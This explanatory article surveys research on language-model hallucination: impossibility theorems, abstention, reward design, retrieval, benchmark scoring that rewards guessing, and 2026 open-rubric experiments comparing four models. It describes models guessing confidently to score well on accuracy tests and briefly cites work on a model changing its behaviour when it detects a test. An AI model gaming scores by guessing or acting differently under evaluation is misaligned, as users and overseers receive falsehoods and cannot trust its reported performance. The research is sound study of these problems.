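### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this result and prove a stronger version, in which every program fails on the same set of correct answers. They argue that the result cannot explain the errors people meet in practice, because it counts inputs without weighting them by how often they occur. For example, if the i-th prompt has probability 2⁻ⁱ, a model that is wrong about every prompt from the 21st onwards fails on infinitely many prompts but errs less than once in a million attempts on average.

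Enough correct training examples can provably bring the probability of an error as close to zero as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and however the prompts are distributed. The proof uses a program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores each training question with its answer and returns an empty text for everything else. Almost all of the probability falls on prompts below some length, and there are only finitely many of those. With enough examples, almost every prompt that a user is likely to send has therefore already appeared in training.

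The number of training examples needed can be enormous. If prompts consist of 26 letters and spaces, and just over 99.5% of them have at most 20 characters, the formula requires more than 10³⁴ examples to guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. By comparison, Llama 3 was trained on about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. Suzuki and colleagues show that no other method could do much better in the worst case. They offer the theorem as a rebuttal of the diagonal argument, not as a practical way to build a chatbot.

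The Rote Memorizer errs only on questions missing from its data, so its error rate is at most the missing mass. A billion statements cover everybody in the toy world, but they leave about 1% of questions uncovered if the obscure people form an endless tail. The theorem therefore fits the lower bound for rare facts. For any fixed distribution, the missing mass eventually vanishes, but no single size of dataset is large enough for every distribution, as Suzuki and colleagues also prove. (They describe the 2024 theorem of Kalai and Vempala as applying when the training data and the real world have different distributions. In fact that theorem draws its training data from the same distribution to which it compares the model.)

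### When a model may abstain

"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 OpenAI preprint, gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. The example is a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never states a falsehood. The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. This is slightly imprecise, because a base model that has seen every fact need not err, and a post-trained model that has to answer every question will still get strangers' birthdays wrong.

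| Result | Models covered | Source of the truth | Conclusion | Status of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Every program that always gives an output | An adversary who knows the model | At least one wrong output | Wrong, unless it is the one correct output |
| Suzuki and colleagues | A memorising program | Anything | Error probability can approach zero | Wrong, unless it is an acceptable output |
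| Kalai and colleagues | Calibrated models with finite data | Random draws, one per question | Error rate of roughly the singleton rate or more | Valid |

These results are compatible, and much of the dispute is about whether failing to answer counts as hallucinating. None of them shows that a model must state falsehoods if it is free to abstain, and all three groups accept that no model can answer every possible question correctly. OpenAI's post on the preprint likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) therefore overstates the case when it asserts that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination, since they guarantee only a baseline rate of questions that a model cannot answer.

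Abstention also has limits. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies how much a program can be guaranteed to answer if it must never err. A model asked whether a given computer program will ever stop running could, for example, run the program for a million steps, answer "yes" if it stops, and abstain otherwise. It would never be wrong, but it would abstain on every program that stops later or runs forever. Running programs for more steps would let it answer more cases, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer all of them correctly.

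In practice, the important measure is how many questions a model can answer before its error rate becomes unacceptable. Pretraining does not optimise that trade-off, so any improvement has to come from later training.

### What post-training can change

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the text people write, but post-training can reward it for correct answers and penalize it for wrong ones. Suppose developers ask the spreading model for birthdays and give it one point for a right date, zero for "I don't know" and minus one for a wrong date. For a person missing from the data, a guess scores −0.995 points on average and an abstention scores zero. For a person in the data, the right date scores one point. Training that raises the average score therefore moves the model towards abstaining on the people it has not seen and answering for everybody else.

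At the end of this training, the model has learned no new birthdays, but its error rate is zero and δ is 0.452, as for the abstaining model described earlier. The model is no longer generatively calibrated, because it now writes "I don't know" where people would have written a date. Kalai and Vempala concluded in 2024 that a model that predicts text well may need post-training to reduce hallucinations about facts that appear only once.

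The reward determines whether the same training procedure teaches a model to guess or to abstain. If a correct birthday earns one point and every other response earns zero, guessing the birthday of an unseen person earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing, so the model learns to guess.

Post-training can also correct some falsehoods directly. The 2025 OpenAI preprint cites evidence that human feedback and related methods reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These should be easier to correct than wrong birthdays, because correcting one misconception can fix the answers to many differently worded questions, while correcting one person's birthday doesn't help the model with anyone else's.

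Sometimes an instruction is enough to make a model abstain when it should. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested prompts that told three older OpenAI models when to abstain. On 50 test items, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped answering questions they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The exact figures mean little for current chatbots because the test was small and the models are old, but the side effect is to be expected. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar facts, it gave fewer wrong answers but also lost a smaller number of correct ones.

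### Telling known facts from unknown ones

To abstain in the right places, a model needs some signal of whether its answer is likely to be right. The spreading model has a perfect signal, because it is unsure of the date only for people missing from its data. Real models have an imperfect one, but there is good evidence that it is useful. The OpenAI preprint cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), among others, for the finding that one can predict whether a model's answer is accurate by questioning the model or by examining its internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

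An experiment in the *Nature* paper gives more direct evidence about abstention, although it had another purpose. Kalai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, once as they stood and once with a note saying that only fully correct answers would receive credit, so it should guess if unsure. The model declined to answer 63.2% of the questions without the note and 1.5% with it. With the note, its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. If the note did not much change its answers to the other questions, only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given without the note. This suggests that the model had mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. But more than half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong, so its signal of whether it knew an answer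 was informative but far from sufficient, or it did not use that signal fully.

A model may need less ability to recognize the limits of its knowledge than to answer correctly. In an example from OpenAI's post, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of the language has to estimate how reliable its answer is. This weakens the assumption that only larger models can avoid hallucination. It also suggests that deciding when to abstain is hardest when a model has partial knowledge, as it does for many of the questions people ask.

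### What retrieval removes

Another remedy is to give the model the missing facts. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt. A date of death that one local newspaper printed once is very hard to learn in pretraining, but easy to copy when the notice is in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical reason for a model to hallucinate when the question is about a document it has been given.

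Suppose a search finds the right record for 80% of the people missing from the toy model's training data. If the model copies the birthdays from those records and keeps guessing about the rest, its error rate falls from 45% to 9%. The remaining errors concern people whose birthdays the search did not find, perhaps because nobody ever published them. The model still has to abstain to avoid those errors.

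The OpenAI preprint also notes that search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word, where the question already contains the information, and that a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when a search finds no clear answer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) reported that grounding answers in documents had begun to make them more accurate, "but not 100%".

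Xu and colleagues exempt models with access to external knowledge from their theorem covering all programs, because such models receive information about the truth from a source other than training examples. But a model and a fixed database together are still one program, and an adversary could choose a truth that contradicts both. The database makes a difference only if it reflects the actual truth.

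### Why guessing may survive

Models still hallucinate, even if they carry a signal of what they know and post-training can teach them to use it. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. Abstaining therefore never beats guessing, because "I don't know" always scores zero, while some possible answer has at least a small chance of being right.

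Penalising errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero, a model that has a probability q of being right expects to score

q − (1 − q)L

from answering. This is positive only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). At 30% confidence, a guess earns 0.3 points on average under plain accuracy. If errors cost 3 points, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and answering pays only above 75% confidence.

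| Cost of an error | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. A test that awards 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for an error makes it worth answering at exactly the same confidence as a test on which errors cost 3 points. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

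Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply may score 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

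A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the scoring rule can matter. On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. By accuracy alone o4-mini is the better model, though it made more than three times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.09 points per error would reverse the ranking. (OpenAI's post gives somewhat different figures, with 75% errors for o4-mini and 26% for the newer model, but the same pattern.)

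Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and the models they release. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores therefore favour models that guess, even if nobody intends it. In their view, a few specialised hallucination tests would not help much, because the many accuracy tests would outweigh them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes the same criticism of reward models, which score a model's responses during post-training. If reward models do penalise abstention, they would affect behaviour more directly than any leaderboard.

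### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might say that a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Several school and university entrance exams have penalized errors, but tests of language models less often include the penalty in the prompt. Without that information, a model can't match its caution to the penalty, so a model that abstains often will score best under some penalties and one that rarely abstains will score best under others. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can do best under all of them by adjusting how often it abstains.

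In February 2026 they tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method was a consistency check in which a model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. They ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, at first without mentioning any scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

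| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined to answer a third of the questions. The toy world suggests why some errors survive. The spreading model picks a new random date each time, so its two guesses about an unseen person rarely match, and the check would cut its error rate from 45% to about 0.1%. The "1 January" model gives the same date every time, so the check would remove none of its errors. Real models seem to fall between these two.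 They often vary their guesses, but on many questions they give the same wrong answer twice.

The check lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check even though it removed nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, giving partial credit for abstaining. With a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30, while the other two models gained less. The check also helped all four models under stated penalties of 3 and 9.

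The check still raised every score when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 to the original answers, which the models had given without being told about it. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The improvement from the check therefore came mostly from the penalty itself rather than from stating it. Stating the penalty also made the models more careful even when the check was not used. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when it was told about the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

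Kalai and colleagues also report that the method helps when the stated penalty is zero, but they changed its second step for that case. The instructions told the models never to abstain, so the second step picked the better of the two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The small gains, such as 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro, show that a second attempt helps a little, but they aren't evidence about abstention.

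The models did not follow the stated rules very well. Under penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to everything. With a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only when the model was more than 75% confident.

### From an incentive to a cause

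The experiment shows that accuracy scores give developers a reason to reject one way of reducing hallucinations, but not that this reason produced the hallucinations of current models. The study did not compare models trained under different scoring rules, and OpenAI acknowledges in its own post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Developers also sometimes resist the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 although it left a third of the questions unanswered. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so Anthropic had accepted a lower score in exchange for fewer errors.

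Kalai and colleagues themselves raise a more practical objection, that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties but keep guessing when someone simply asks a question. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gives some grounds for this worry. In tests of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, exam-like prompts mostly changed the style of its answers, making them longer and more hedged. Wording about incentives changed the mix of errors more than the number of correct answers. Open rubrics are meant to change that mix, but it is unclear how far the change would carry over to ordinary conversation.

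Tests with a hidden but sensible penalty would be closer to normal use. The penalty is hard to choose, however, because an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. Kalai and colleagues argued in the 2025 preprint that developers would struggle to agree on the right thresholds unless the instructions stated them, and that stated thresholds allow objective grading even if the values are somewhat arbitrary. Their scoring also has categories only for correct answers, errors and abstentions. It has none for a reply such as "some time in autumn, I think", which may be more useful than either a guess or a refusal.

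The incentive argument is plausible and partly tested, but the statistical lower bound for base models does not depend on it. If every benchmark adopted open rubrics, post-training would have a better target, but pretraining would still produce models that guess.

### Error rates in 2026

"Hallucination rate" has several meanings, and which one is used can change which model looks best, as the SimpleQA results for OpenAI's two small models show.

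| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 21% | 77% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 57% | 79% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |

The measure in the last row is how often a model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, when it does not have the right answer. It is a poor guide to how often a user will meet a falsehood. Of the four larger models, Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest errors on SimpleQA, but its rate by this measure was well over 90% because it hardly ever abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of about 48%, although it gave slightly more wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro.

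The same distinction applies to a widely quoted result from April 2026. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet recorded on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, with 57% of answers correct, but also a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be shares of all questions. If the hallucination rate is a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly, then it answered at most about 39% of all questions wrongly, far fewer than nine in ten, and abstained on only a few per cent, which is a poor record of abstention. The website also calls the outcome "structurally inevitable" and says the *Nature* paper explains why. Kalai and colleagues make no such claim, and their own results include models that abstained far more often.

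These figures cover models from early 2026 or before, not the newer ones released since. The test designers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the figures overstate how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. An answer marked wrong is also not always a hallucination. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that when a test requires an exact match, a valid answer may be missing from the key. These limitations do not easily explain the large differences in how often models abstain. On the same questions and with no special instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 1% of the time, so how often a model guesses depends heavily on choices its developers make after pretraining.
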